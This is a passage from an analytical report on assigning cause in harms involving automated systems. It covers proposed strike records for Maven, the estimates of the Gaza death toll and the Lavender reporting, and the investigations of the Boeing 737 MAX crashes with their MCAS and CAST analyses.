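| Field | Example | Use to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Strike number | 0214 | Ties the other entries to one strike |
| System | Maven, image-recognition model | Establishes whether an AI component was in use |
| Version | 4.2, installed 20 January | Allows a rerun of the same model on the same image |
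| Output | "Rocket launcher", 81% confidence, image from 14:10 on 1 February | Allows a comparison with what was really there |
| User action | Analyst confirmed the label after six minutes with drone video | Indicates whether anyone had other grounds for the strike |

Staff would need to fill in the record even when they used no AI, and write "none" under "System". Otherwise a blank could mean that they used no model or that they used one and didn't record it, and a later reviewer could again report only "no indication" of AI use.

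To begin judging whether the software made a difference, investigators need to know what it produced and what the user did. A yes or no on whether AI was used would not be enough, because for the Iran campaign nearly every answer would be yes.

Part of this system may already exist. In 2025, the then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs Project Maven, said the agency had a standard disclosure for intelligence products made with AI. Someone would have to copy that disclosure into the strike file.

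The military could keep such records classified and publish only whether an AI component was in use. Releasing the records themselves could help an enemy. Decoys already confuse Maven, according to Airwars, and an enemy who knew which images it had misread could build better ones. The Pentagon already did something similar when it reported the deaths and injuries at the Syrian weapons range but kept the location secret, and its rules require assessments of civilian harm no matter how sensitive the operation is. Outsiders would still have to trust the published answer unless Congress or an inspector general could check it against the classified records.

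The burden on staff is a more serious objection. Nobody knows in advance which strikes will harm civilians, so staff would have to create a record for every strike, and there were about 13,500 in the Iran campaign. Few records would need close study, however. Singh and Ali (2026) reported that the Pentagon attributed all 153 civilian deaths it recorded for 2025 to three strikes in Yemen, and had 15 other incidents there under assessment in February 2026.

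Software could do most of this work. According to CSIS, analysts already check Maven's labels inside the program, so the program could automatically save the label, the version and the time of each click. At 10 megabytes a strike, records for the whole Iran campaign would take up 135 gigabytes, which would fit on a laptop. If an analyst also spent one minute explaining each decision, the explanations would take 225 hours in total.

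Those explanations would probably be the weakest part of the record. An analyst with hundreds of targets to approve might paste in the same sentence every time. Automatic timestamps would be harder to fake. If they showed that the analyst had the image open for only four seconds, investigators could give the explanation less weight.

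## Gaza and the share of a war's deaths due to targeting software

A record of each strike would help investigators examine individual events. Critics of the Israeli military have made a larger claim about the war in Gaza, that targeting software accounts for much of its death toll. The war began after Hamas, the armed group that governed Gaza, attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. To test the claim, an investigator needs the war's total death toll and a way to divide it by cause. Researchers have considerably narrowed the range of estimates for the total, but nobody outside the Israeli military has the data to divide it.

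### Lavender and the Gospel

Most public knowledge of the software comes from two investigations by the Israeli sister publications +972 Magazine and Local Call. The first, in late 2023, described the Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew), a system that recommends buildings to bomb. Common Dreams reported that its sources were seven current and former intelligence officials, all anonymous. The second, +972's *‘Lavender’*, by the journalist Yuval Abraham, was published in April 2024. It drew on six intelligence officers and described a system that marks people. The Conversation reported that a third program, Where's Daddy?, alerted the military when a marked man came home, often to his family.

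The officers said Lavender used data from mass surveillance of Gaza's residents. Engineers had trained it on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it scored almost every resident from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to either group. Changing phones often or being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant could raise a score.

+972 reported that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people and that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was male. At that speed, one officer could review all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or about five working weeks.

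The officers put the error rate at about 10 per cent, based on several hundred names that staff checked by hand. If staff checked 300 names and found 30 wrong, the true rate could plausibly be from 7 to 13 per cent, a fairly narrow range. The checkers' standard for a correct result is less certain. One source said that the training data included civil defence workers, and a checker with an equally loose definition of membership would have marked a civil defence worker as correctly identified.

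The Israeli military replied that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must examine each target independently. If so, Lavender may not contain any AI. The evidence favours the officers on that point. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of the AI centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described software that found new Hamas members by their similarity to known ones. But the lecture does not establish how far the army relied on such software after October 2023.

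No outsider has inspected the model, its training data, the scores, the hand-checked sample or the log of strikes. The figures of 37,000 people, 20 seconds and 10 per cent all come from anonymous officers, and the military's account of its review process is just as hard to check.

### The Health Ministry's lists

Gaza's Health Ministry, part of the Hamas-run government, keeps the official count of the dead. Hospitals and morgues record the bodies that reach them, and since January 2024 relatives have been able to report other deaths through an online form. Nearly every entry has a name, sex, age and national ID number. Spagat (2025), an economist who studies war deaths, pointed out that Israel has Gaza's population registry, so it is in an excellent position to check the list for invented people.

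The quality of the lists has varied. Airwars corroborated the first, from October 2023, but later lists had many missing ages and ID numbers, according to ReliefWeb. By early April 2024 the ministry's total was nearly 11,000 higher than the number of people it had named. A later list was much more accurate, with faulty ID numbers in about 1 per cent of entries. The thirteenth list, which runs to 10 November 2025, has 68,820 unique entries, according to the analyst Gabriel Epstein (2026). Epstein, once sceptical of the lists, found only 24 duplicates and 38 faulty ID numbers in this one, Common Dreams reported.

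The ministry has also removed names without announcing it, which critics treated as evidence that the death toll was inflated. Euronews (2025) reported that about 3,400 people on lists from August and October 2024, including at least 1,000 children, were missing from the March 2025 list. In *Hundreds of names removed from official Gaza war death list*, van der Merwe (2025) of Sky News counted 1,852 removals since October. Relatives had submitted 97 per cent of those names through the online form. The ministry's head of statistics said that some of the people had died naturally or were alive in prison, and that he had removed the rest as a precaution, pending a judicial investigation of each case.

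An entry can disappear from the ministry's list without the death being withdrawn. Iraq Body Count's *Gaza’s victim details and victim deniers* examined 881 disputed ID numbers and found that 564 failed the validity check for Palestinian IDs, so they were either provisional or mistyped. If the ministry corrects such a number, comparing the lists by ID will show one person removed and another added. Epstein found that the ministry had also restored 158 names it had removed by March 2025, according to Common Dreams. The removals show that the ministry had accepted some family reports too readily, but they are poor evidence of a plan to exaggerate the death toll, since a ministry with such a plan would have little reason to delete names.

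Gaza's official death toll stood at 74,812 on 5 December 2026, according to *Gaza death toll surges to 74,812 since onset of Israeli aggression*, a report by the Palestinian state news agency WAFA. Increases in the toll do not closely match the number of people being killed at the time. The toll was 69,513 on 19 November 2025, according to OCHA, the UN's humanitarian office. It rose by 5,299 in just over a year, but the number killed since the October 2025 ceasefire rose by only 1,459 and the number of bodies recovered by 288. Most of the other 3,552 are probably older deaths that a ministerial committee approved late, as it did with 279 deaths in one week of November 2025.

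Israel long questioned these totals. In January 2026, Reuters (2026) relayed Israeli media reports that senior military officials now accepted a figure of around 70,000. A military spokesman denied the reports, according to The New Arab's *Israel denies accepting Gaza health ministry death toll* (2026). The anonymous briefing is weak evidence by itself, but the military does not seem to have published a total of its own.

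### Estimating deaths that nobody recorded

Even an honestly compiled list of the dead leaves out people whose bodies nobody recovered and whose relatives never reported them. Capture-recapture estimates their number from the overlap between separate lists. Biologists use it to estimate fish populations by marking one catch, releasing it and seeing how many of the next catch are marked.

Suppose a hospital list has 600 names, a list of obituaries has 400, and 300 names are on both. The hospital list therefore contains 75 per cent of the people in the obituaries. If it also contains 75 per cent of all the dead, the total is 600 ÷ 0.75, or 800. The general formula is

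N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists and m is the number of people on both. The two lists together name 700 different people, so about 100 of the dead are on neither.

The formula works only if being on one list doesn't affect the chance of being on the other, and if staff match the names correctly. In each row below, the lists have 600 and 400 names and the true number of dead is 800.

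| What happens | Names found on both lists | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The lists are independent and the matching is right | 300 | 800 |
| Well-connected families tend to get onto both lists | 375 | 640 |
| Families skip the second list if a hospital has recorded the death | 200 | 1,200 |
| Staff miss 60 true matches because of spelling | 240 | 1,000 |
| Staff wrongly match 60 pairs of different people | 360 | 667 |

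Researchers cannot tell from two lists alone whether the lists depend on each other, but they can check with a third. Suppose obituaries name 400 people, of whom 200 are on a hospital list and 200 are on a list of family reports. If those two lists were independent, about 100 of the 400 would be on both. If only 80 are, families are probably less likely to report a death that a hospital has already recorded.

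The third list also helps correct for this. Of the 400 people in the obituaries, 80 are on both other lists, 120 only on the hospital list, 120 only on the family list and 80 on neither. Suppose that, among people without obituaries, 100 are on both lists, 500 only on the hospital list and 300 only on the family list. If the lists were independent, the number on neither would be 500 × 300 ÷ 100, or 1,500. Multiplying by (80 × 80) ÷ (120 × 120) to adjust for the pattern among people with obituaries lowers the estimate to about 667. This assumes that the lists depend on each other in the same way among people without obituaries, which nobody can check without a fourth list.

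Jamaluddine, Abukmail and colleagues (2025), in *Traumatic injury mortality in the Gaza Strip*, applied the method to three lists of deaths, drawn from hospital records, the ministry's online form and obituaries on social media. They fitted several models with different assumptions about how the lists depended on one another, and averaged the results. They estimated 64,260 deaths from injuries up to 30 June 2024, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 55,298 to 78,525. The ministry counted about 37,900 for the same period, 41 per cent fewer than the estimate.

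The estimate would be too high if the researchers missed matches between the lists. They compiled the obituaries by hand, and some lacked details that the other lists had, NZ Herald reported. Critics could also object that two of the three lists came from the ministry. Plausible models gave intervals that ran from 47,457 to 88,332, but even the bottom of that range is well above 37,900.

Capture-recapture also assumes that every entry is a real death. If the ministry had invented 100 names, none would match an obituary, and they would raise the estimate of unrecorded deaths. DW reported that the comparison with obituaries found no extra names in the ministry's records. But a missing obituary could not prove that a name was invented, so the checks on ID numbers are better evidence against invention.

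### Asking 2,000 households

*Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict* (Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) uses a household survey instead of the ministry's lists. Between 30 December 2024 and 5 January 2025, Palestinian interviewers visited 2,000 households at 200 sampling points. In each, one adult listed everyone who had lived there on 6 October 2023 and then said what had happened to each person. Listing the household first makes it harder to include a relative who had died but lived elsewhere.

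The households had 9,729 members, of whom 393 had died violently. The researchers weighted the sample to match Gaza's pre-war population by age, sex, home district and household size, so each violent death represented about 190. This gave an estimate of 75,200 violent deaths, with a 95 per cent interval of 63,600 to 86,800. The ministry's figure for the same period was 49,090. Women, children and older people made up 56.2 per cent of the deaths in the survey and 54.0 per cent in the ministry's records. The researchers also estimated 8,540 non-violent deaths beyond the number expected in peacetime, which the ministry's toll does not cover.

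Some of the survey's gaps would make the estimate too low. Interviewers could not reach families with no survivors, and the researchers counted an estimated 12,200 missing people as alive. The teams could not enter northern Gaza, Gaza City or Rafah, so they interviewed people displaced from those areas. If mortality was higher among those who stayed, the estimate could rise by 7 to 27 per cent. The published interval accounts for sampling error but not for these gaps.

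The main criticism is that the sample was not representative. The demographer Sergio DellaPergola and the data analyst Mark Zlochin made it in a letter to the journal that published the survey, according to AlphaGalileo's *Study Challenges Reliability of Widely Cited Gaza Mortality Survey*. Zlochin gave the details in The Jewish Chronicle. One team did about 8 per cent of the interviews but recorded a quarter of the violent deaths. The households it interviewed averaged 3.7 people, against 5.5 in Gaza as a whole. In one place it found deaths in 10 of 20 households, while another team a few buildings away found none. GPS traces also showed interviewers clustering along main roads.

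The researchers replied that this team had worked in heavily attacked areas and in shelters that gave priority to bereaved families, and that its interviews did not differ when a supervisor was present. These explanations make it less likely that deaths were invented, but the survey would still overestimate the toll if its sample included too many such shelters. Without this team, the estimate is 64,100, with an interval of 54,100 to 74,100, which is entirely above the ministry's figure. Zlochin also excludes a second unusual team. Excluding both lowers the original estimate by more than a fifth and brings the ministry's figure within the margin of error. If the drop is only slightly more than a fifth, the central estimate is still almost 60,000. His criticism therefore weakens the case for a large undercount, but it is not evidence that the ministry exaggerated.

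DellaPergola had also warned that if a family split up during the war, both halves might report the same death. Spagat answered that the chance of picking both halves was tiny, because the survey sampled only 2,000 of roughly 400,000 households. That resolves the concern about double reporting, but a family that splits in two also has twice the chance of being selected. The survey would therefore overstate the toll if bereaved families split up more often than others, and understate it if they split up less often.

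| Source | Period, from 7 October 2023 | Violent deaths | 95% interval | Ministry's count for the period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamaluddine and colleagues | To 30 June 2024 | 64,260 | 55,298–78,525 | About 37,900 |
| Spagat and colleagues | To 5 January 2025 | 75,200 | 63,600–86,800 | 49,090 |
| Health Ministry | To 5 December 2026 | 74,812 | None | 74,812 |

The two studies support each other, since they used different methods and found similar undercounts, of about 41 and 35 per cent. Their estimates differ by about 11,000 deaths, and so do the ministry's counts for the two periods, but the intervals are so wide that this match is partly luck. The ministry's latest total is very close to the survey's estimate, but this doesn't confirm either figure, because the survey ended 23 months earlier.

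### The al-Ahli hospital explosion

On 17 October 2023 an explosion killed people sheltering in the grounds of al-Ahli hospital in Gaza City. The Health Ministry blamed an Israeli air strike and put the toll at 471, after early reports of 500. Israel blamed a misfired Palestinian rocket. US intelligence agencies agreed with Israel and put the toll at 100 to 300, probably at the low end. In November 2023 Human Rights Watch concluded that the likely cause was a rocket of a type Palestinian armed groups use. It could not corroborate the toll of 471 and thought it out of proportion to the visible damage. The research group Forensic Architecture has disputed the rocket explanation.

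If 100 people died in the hospital explosion, the ministry overstated the toll by 371. That was more than a tenth of the roughly 3,500 deaths it had reported in the war by then, but it is 0.5 per cent of the latest total. Officials announced the hospital toll within a day. Nine days after the explosion, the same ministry published the list of names that Airwars corroborated, which came from records of individual bodies. JTA's *IDF official says 71,000 killed in Gaza war* reports that Israeli officials often contested the tolls of particular incidents but had not officially disputed the overall figure for some time.

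The list of the dead is good, but it cannot confirm the figure of 471 because its entries do not record where anyone died. They also do not record the weapon, so if a Palestinian rocket did hit al-Ahli, the official total includes its victims along with those of Israeli strikes. An investigator therefore cannot use the list to find out how many people died in strikes that software had recommended.

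### From marked targets to a share of the deaths

It is tempting to compare the 37,000 people Lavender marked with the 74,812 dead and conclude that software caused about half the deaths. But a mark is not a death, and one strike can kill a marked man and ten of his neighbours. An investigator would need to calculate

share = S × d × (1 − r) ÷ T

where S is the number of strikes on targets the software supplied, d is the average number of deaths per strike, r is the fraction of those deaths that would have happened without the software, and T is the toll of the war.

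Nobody outside the Israeli military knows what share of the deaths in the Gaza war that began in October 2023 were due to targeting software. Aviv Kochavi, who led the military during the May 2021 war in Gaza, said that its software then produced 100 targets a day and that forces attacked half of them. The army may never have found many of the people marked by Lavender. Lavender and the Gospel can also lead to the same strike, if the Gospel recommends a building where a marked man lives. Many deaths in the war came from shelling and gunfire in ground fighting, which may have had nothing to do with either system.

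The average number of deaths per strike is a little easier to estimate because, according to Common Dreams, Israeli leaders know roughly how many civilians each attack is likely to kill. The military may therefore have a forecast on file for every strike, although forecasts can be badly wrong. Outsiders who based the average on well-known cases would probably set it too high, because strikes that kill whole families attract more attention than those that kill one man.

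The hardest part is estimating what would have happened without the software. A source in *Israel's AI-Aided Bomb Targeting Creates Massacre 'Factory' in Gaza* contrasts 100 targets in a day with times when the military produced 50 in a year. Fifty a year is a peacetime rate, and using it as the wartime baseline would imply that almost none of the strikes would have happened without the software. In its 2014 war in Gaza, the military struck between about 5,300 and 6,200 targets in 51 days, or up to 122 a day. In the first 35 days of the war that began in 2023, it struck 15,000, or about 430 a day. If the 2014 pace is what the military could have managed without the software, it would have struck about a quarter as many targets.

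The 2014 war is also an imperfect comparison, because Israel's leaders wanted a much larger campaign after the October attack. One of Abraham's sources described constant pressure to supply more targets. That could mean targets were scarce and the software allowed more bombing, or that commanders would have bombed something else without it. If they had turned to cruder bombing that killed more people, r would be above 1 and the software would have lowered the toll.

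The inputs below are invented, with a toll of 75,000 in each case.

| Case | Strikes (S) | Deaths per strike (d) | Deaths in those strikes | Would have happened anyway (r) | Deaths due to software | Share of toll |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3,000 | 2 | 6,000 | 80% | 1,200 | 1.6% |
| Middle | 8,000 | 3 | 24,000 | 50% | 12,000 | 16% |
| High | 15,000 | 4 | 60,000 | 10% | 54,000 | 72% |

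The highest answer is 45 times the lowest. Knowing the toll more precisely would hardly help, since the middle answer would be 18 per cent with a toll of 65,000 and 13 per cent with a toll of 90,000. A complete log of strikes and their victims would help much more, because it would establish S and d. But even if the 24,000 deaths in the middle case were confirmed, the share could still be anywhere from zero to 32 per cent, depending on r.

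Lavender's reported error rate gives a rough idea of the harm from the model's mistakes, but not of the harm from using a model at all. Suppose that 100 strikes on marked men each killed the man and three bystanders, and that the model had marked 10 of the men wrongly. A perfect model would have prevented those 10 strikes and their 40 deaths, or 10 per cent of the 400. The other 360 deaths, 270 of them bystanders, came from strikes on men it had marked correctly.

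The rules for approving strikes also affect the death toll. Suchman, a scholar of military technology, notes that the Gospel investigation also described looser limits on expected civilian casualties and wider permission to bomb non-military targets. People made those decisions. Suppose software triples the number of strikes from 1,000 to 3,000, and looser rules raise the deaths per strike from 2 to 10. Total deaths would then rise from 2,000 to 30,000.

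| | Strict rules | Loose rules |
|---|---|---|
| Without the software | 2,000 deaths | 10,000 deaths |
| With the software | 6,000 deaths | 30,000 deaths |

In the actual case, with 30,000 deaths, removing the software would save 20,000 lives, or 67 per cent, and restoring the strict rules would save 24,000, or 80 per cent. The shares add up to 147 per cent because most of the deaths depended on both the software and the loosened rules. A commander who loosened the rules could not use the software's 67 per cent to claim that the rules accounted for only the remaining third.

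## The Boeing 737 MAX crashes and how air accident investigators assign cause

Nobody disputes how many people died aboard the two Boeing 737 MAX flights that crashed, so we can use them to examine the question of cause separately, which the Gaza figures leave open. On 29 October 2018 Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea shortly after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people aboard. Even these totals needed a little care, because Lion Air's load sheet showed only 188 people and the usual combined figure of 346 leaves out a volunteer diver who died during the search.

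In both crashes, a flight-control function on the Boeing 737 MAX 8 called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor gave a wrong reading. Investigators recovered the flight data and cockpit voice recorders from each crash. The agencies that worked on the Ethiopian crash had the same recordings but published different accounts of its cause.

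### How MCAS worked

MCAS was conventional automation, with rules that engineers wrote by hand. It was not a trained model and therefore not an AI component.

Boeing added MCAS because the MAX handled differently from earlier 737s at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. MCAS could act only when a pilot was flying manually with the flaps up. (SKYbrary's summary of the Ethiopian crash, *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, wrongly states that MCAS required the autopilot to be on.) The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor showed a high angle, MCAS turned the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, by 0.27 degrees a second for about nine seconds, a total of roughly 2.5 degrees. A pilot could stop it with the trim switches on the control column, but it would start again five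 seconds after the pilot released them if the reading was still high.

The case is still relevant to AI components. Software that works as specified can cause a disaster if its input is wrong, and the wrong database label at Minab may have had a similar effect. Boeing also relied on people to catch the software's mistakes, as makers of decision-support systems do.

### The rules under Annex 13

Governments investigate air crashes under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, maintains the annex. According to SKYbrary's *ICAO Laws and Regulations* (2022), the annex makes preventing accidents the "sole objective" of an investigation, which does not assign blame or liability. Courts and prosecutors can do that separately.

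The country where the aircraft crashed leads the inquiry but can delegate some or all of the work, according to Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and manufactured, and the country where its operator is based, can each send an accredited representative with advisers, according to IFALPA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance*. Indonesia therefore led the Lion Air inquiry and Ethiopia led the Ethiopian Airlines inquiry. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part in both because Boeing is American.

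Ethiopia had the flight recorders read near Paris, at the laboratory of the BEA, the French accident investigation agency. Ethiopian investigators took them there and supervised the work, according to the final report of Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (EAIB), *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022). Staff from Boeing and from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the MAX, also took part. They knew the aircraft well, but their organizations' decisions were also under investigation. The presence of foreign agencies made it harder for a company or government to misreport the data.

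Annex 13 restricts the use of cockpit voice recordings outside the investigation, partly so that pilots don't have to fear their words being used in a lawsuit. Investigators can publish passages relevant to their analysis. The lead country must send its draft report to the other countries involved, which have 60 days to comment. It must then accept the comments or, if the country that made them asks, attach them to the report.

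The final report should appear within a year if possible. Indonesia took four days less than a year, but Ethiopia took three years and nine months. Delays are common. The airline association IATA found that only 48 per cent of accidents since 2018 had a published final report, according to CAPA's *ICAO updates accident investigation framework to address conflicts of interest*. The law firm DAC Beachcroft names parallel criminal proceedings as the most frequent cause of delay. Governments can also depart from parts of ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024) if they notify ICAO, according to the annex's foreword.

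### What the recorders showed

The Lion Air aircraft had received a replacement sensor in Denpasar, Bali, the day before it crashed. The sensor read 21 degrees too high. A Florida company, Xtra Aerospace, had miscalibrated it during a repair, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). On the flight to Jakarta the evening before the crash, MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the crew cut power to the stabiliser's motor and flew on by hand. They reported some faults after landing but did not mention the stick shaker, a stall warning that vibrates the control column, or that they had cut the motor's power.

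The next morning's recording has the same 21-degree difference between the sensors and the same stall warning, starting at take-off. After the flaps came up, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The captain repeatedly countered it with the trim switches, then handed control to the first officer. The first officer's inputs were shorter, and the aircraft dived.

The Ethiopian recording is easier to follow because MCAS issued only four commands. Lower stabiliser settings in the table push the nose further down.

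| Time (UTC) | Event | Stabiliser setting |
|---|---|---|
| 05:38:44 | Left sensor starts to go wrong and soon reads 74.5°, while the right reads about 15° | 5.6 |
| 05:39:23 | Autopilot engages on the third attempt, then disconnects after about half a minute | 5.6 to 4.6 |
| 05:40:00 | First MCAS activation, for nine seconds | 4.6 to 2.1 |
| 05:40:14 | Captain trims the nose up for two seconds | 2.1 to 2.3 |
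| 05:40:22 | Second activation, which the captain cuts short and reverses with nine seconds of trim | 2.3 to 0.4, then back to 2.3 |
| 05:40:38 | Crew cut power to the stabiliser's motor | 2.3 |
| 05:40:43 | Third MCAS command, with no movement | 2.3 |
| 05:43:11 | Crew have restored the power and trim up briefly | About 2.3 |
| 05:43:21 | Fourth activation, for five seconds | 2.3 to 1.0 |
| 05:43:44 | Recordings end at about 500 knots, with the nose more than 40° down | About 1 |

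While the power was off, the pilots pulled on the control columns with an average force of 94 pounds. The engines stayed at take-off thrust, and the aircraft exceeded its speed limit of 340 knots. The first officer tried to turn the stabiliser by hand and reported that it was not working. According to SKYbrary, Ethiopia found that turning the wheel would have taken too much force and time.

The recorder had no channel for MCAS, so EAIB inferred each activation from other data. The autopilot had to be off, the flaps had to be up, and the flight computer had to have commanded the nose down at MCAS's rate or for its length of time, starting five seconds after any manual trim. The recorder also had no channel for the position of the cut-out switches, but it logged the computer's commands whether or not the motor had power. A command without any movement therefore meant that the crew had cut the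 power.

Investigators could identify MCAS's activity by its signature because the system followed fixed, known rules. A trained model may have no such signature, in which case investigators would need a direct record of its output.

Some warnings also went unrecorded. The French investigation agency, BEA, worked out from calculations and a simulator that messages about conflicting speeds and altitudes must have appeared on both pilots' displays. Neither pilot mentioned them on the voice recording, so BEA concluded that the crew had most probably not seen them. This is a reasonable inference, but a pilot struggling with the controls could also see a message and not mention it.

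### Indonesia's nine contributing factors

Indonesia's transport safety committee listed nine contributing factors to the Lion Air crash in chronological order, without ranking them or choosing a single cause. The committee's definition of a contributing factor, reprinted by World of Aviation, covers any action, omission, event or condition whose removal would have made the accident less likely or less severe. This standard is weaker than the but-for test.

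Three of the factors concern the design. Boeing made wrong assumptions about how pilots would respond, it relied on those assumptions to judge a single sensor acceptable, and the single sensor left MCAS vulnerable. Two more are the lack of guidance about MCAS in manuals and training, and an alert for disagreement between the sensors that Boeing had not enabled correctly. The next three concern maintenance. Xtra miscalibrated the sensor, the installation test in Denpasar did not reveal the error, and the previous crew left important symptoms out of the log. The last is that the crew on the final flight could not manage the alerts, the repeated MCAS activations and the radio calls at once.

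Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, summarises the report as concluding that Boeing was the catalyst. That is fair given how many factors lead back to the company, but the committee did not assign Boeing a share of the cause.

The previous evening's flight is close to a natural experiment, because it had the same aircraft, sensor and software, and everyone survived. It shows that a crew could overcome the fault, but not that an ordinary crew would. An off-duty pilot was also in the cockpit, and someone who is not flying has more time to think.

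### The dispute over flight 302

The EAIB named a single probable cause: repeated nose-down inputs from MCAS that the crew could not recover from. The ten contributing factors it listed, as reproduced by SKYbrary, all concern MCAS or Boeing's work on alerts, training and manuals, rather than the crew or the airline.

The NTSB had commented on two drafts of the Ethiopian report. According to the NTSB (2022), Ethiopia neither accepted the agency's latest comments nor attached them to the final report, which instead linked to an older version. The NTSB took the unusual step of publishing the comments itself, and the French published theirs about a week later. AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023) describes the Ethiopian report as blaming Boeing alone.

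The three agencies agree that the left sensor's reading was wrong but disagree about why. The Ethiopian investigators pointed to electrical problems that dated from the aircraft's production. The NTSB found that an object, most likely a bird, had struck the sensor and broken off its vane. The BEA agreed with the NTSB, citing wind-tunnel tests and modelling by the sensor's manufacturer that ruled out every explanation except an impact.

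Flight data alone cannot easily show whether a bird or an electrical fault made the sensor's reading jump. The recorder shows the reading jump within a second and a warning about the sensor's heater a few seconds later. A bird that tore off the vane would also have broken the heater's wires, and an electrical fault could have affected both the reading and the heater. The manufacturer's tests support a bird strike, although the manufacturer had an interest in clearing its product. The vane would be better evidence. If a bird broke it off just after take-off, it fell near the runway, about 50 kilometres from the crater.

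The agencies also disagree about the pilots. The NTSB argued that the crew could have recovered with the procedures they had, and that their poor use of trim and thrust was also a cause. The BEA focused more on the 76 seconds before MCAS first activated. The captain kept trying to engage the autopilot when the stall procedure required him to disconnect it. The crew left the automatic throttle on, and the first officer, who had 361 hours of flying experience, seemed overwhelmed.

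The recorded numbers support the claim that recovery was possible, at least for the first minute, so "unrecoverable" is too strong. The captain's nine seconds of trim moved the stabiliser from 0.4 to 2.3 units, about 0.21 units a second. At that rate, another 11 seconds would have returned it to 4.6, its setting before the first activation, and cutting the power then would have kept it there.

But calculations made afterwards don't show what a pilot could reasonably have worked out while a stall warning was shaking the control column. BEA reported that crews who flew the scenario in Boeing's simulator found it instinctive to keep trimming, though those crews presumably knew what kind of failure to expect.

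A third disagreement is about what Boeing had told pilots. The NTSB called Ethiopia's finding about missing MCAS documentation misleading, because Boeing had informed every MAX operator four months before the crash. Boeing's bulletin, as reproduced in SKYbrary, describes the repeated nose-down movement and how to stop it, but does not use the name MCAS. According to BEA, the airline had distributed the information only through a tablet system that could not confirm whether pilots had understood it.

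All three agencies had some reason for bias. Ethiopia's government owns the airline, and the NTSB is American, as are Boeing and the FAA. France is home to Airbus, Boeing's main rival, so the French criticism of the crew deserves some extra weight, though a French company makes half of each MAX engine.

Most of the dispute is about which alternative to compare with the crash. The aircraft would almost certainly have landed safely if MCAS had checked both sensors, and probably also if the crew had trimmed fully before cutting power to the electric trim. Both the design of MCAS and the crew's actions therefore pass the but-for test, and a report that lists only one of them is incomplete.

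### One cause or many

After the Indonesian report, Lion Air said it was essential to find the "root cause" as well as the contributing factors, the Los Angeles Times reported. US law similarly directs the NTSB to establish a probable cause, which it usually publishes with contributing factors. To state a cause in a single sentence, investigators have to decide what mattered most, and a regulator can act on that sentence quickly. If they list nine factors without ranking them, each company can point to the factors attributed to others.

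Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues that the search for a root cause does more harm than good. Any chain of events can be traced back indefinitely, so investigators have to stop somewhere, usually at a familiar failure or at the last person who touched the controls. Naming one cause also gives a false sense that fixing it will prevent the next accident.

The two MAX crashes support her. If investigators had decided that the root cause of the Lion Air crash was the miscalibrated sensor, the remedy would have been to fix or close the repair shop, Xtra. The FAA did revoke Xtra's certificate on the day the report came out. But Xtra had nothing to do with the sensor on the Ethiopian Airlines plane, so closing it the day after the first crash would not have prevented the second.

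Her argument is weaker when the probable cause concerns the design. A regulator that accepted Ethiopia's probable cause would have fixed MCAS, the most urgent task, but would not have changed how the airline informed its pilots.

### CAST and the single sensor

Leveson's alternative, Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST), treats an accident as a failure to control a hazard. Investigators define the hazard and the rule that should have prevented it. They then map the control structure, which consists of the people, organisations and machines that were supposed to enforce the rule, and the information that passed between them. They ask why each one's action seemed reasonable at the time, then look for flaws in the structure as a whole. Finally, they recommend changes.

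For example, Boeing let MCAS act on one sensor. The hazard is that automatic trim could fly the aircraft into the ground. A rule to prevent this might be that no single false reading may produce more nose-down trim than a crew can reliably counter.

| Controller | What it did | Why this seemed reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's engineers | Used one sensor and let MCAS activate repeatedly | They expected pilots to recognise the movement and trim against it within seconds, so they did not class the failure as severe enough to require a second sensor |
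| FAA | Certified the design | It had delegated much of the work to Boeing staff and did not fully understand a late change that raised MCAS's limit from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees |
| MCAS | Pushed the nose down | Its rules had no step for comparing the sensors |
| Airlines | Trained pilots with Boeing's material | The material did not cover MCAS |
| Pilots | Countered some of the movement | They faced several alerts at once, few of which pointed to the stabiliser |

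The next step in CAST is to examine how these decisions interacted. Boeing relied on pilots as the second safeguard, but they could fill that role only if Boeing and the airlines prepared them for it. The FAA relied on Boeing's assessment, which had considered the stabiliser's movement without all the alerts that would accompany it. Boeing also had a commercial reason to treat MCAS as a minor addition, because it wanted airlines to be able to move pilots from the older 737 without simulator time. One obvious recommendation is to use two sensors, which Boeing adopted before the MAX returned to service in late 2020. CAST also leads to the recommendation that nobody should count a human as a safeguard until ordinary crews have been tested with every alert sounding.

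CAST's drawbacks are that it takes longer than naming a cause, needs access to internal documents, and does not rank the controllers. Investigators also still have to choose where the system ends. They could have added airline customers, Congress or Boeing's shareholders to the table.

### Proposals for investigating AI accidents

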